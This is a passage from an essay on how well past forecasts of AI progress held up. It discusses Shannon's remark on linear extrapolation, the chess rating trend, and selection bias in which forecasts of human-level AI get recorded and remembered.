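Forecasts that predict advances too late are usually based on an earlier, slower pace of progress. Examples include the forecasts of Hanson's language experts and the 2022 survey respondents, and the S-curve whose ceiling newer models passed within months. Claude Shannon described part of the problem in 1963, when he wrote that people extend the future along a straight line while science and technology tend to grow exponentially, so their prophecies are usually too conservative. He added that they also miss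 sudden changes of kind, and predict faster trains when they should predict aeroplanes.

Shannon's advice would have helped in forecasting computing power, but applied carelessly to chess it would have made forecasts worse. Chess ratings rose in a straight line because the rating scale already accounted for exponential growth. Anyone who curved the forecast upwards because technology grows exponentially would have expected a computer champion too soon.

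### Which forecasts people remember

All of this evidence comes from forecasts that someone recorded and kept. Muehlhauser notes that 46 of the 65 predictions he studied come from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close circle of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s, and people one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012. Contractors for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety group with ties to those futurists, assembled the collection. If they had known more machine learning researchers, they might have found quite different dates. Most early papers in the field gave no date, and a researcher who thought human-level AI was centuries off had little reason to write that down.

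People also remember striking results better than dull ones. Turing's fifty-year forecast and Simon's ten-year forecast are famous because they failed, and Kurzweil's forecast for 2029 is famous because it might come true. Coles's chess extrapolation may have the same selection bias. People cite it as a success because the line held, but nobody has counted the other lines that people drew through AI data in 1993.

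Coles wrote that speech, robotics and common sense had no scale like the chess rating, so working out how to measure them was part of the challenge. A forecaster in 1993 could not have drawn a trend line for those subjects, so we can't back-test the method on them. The cases we can test are the ones in which extrapolation had its best chance, and its record on them probably overstates how well it would work for HLMI.
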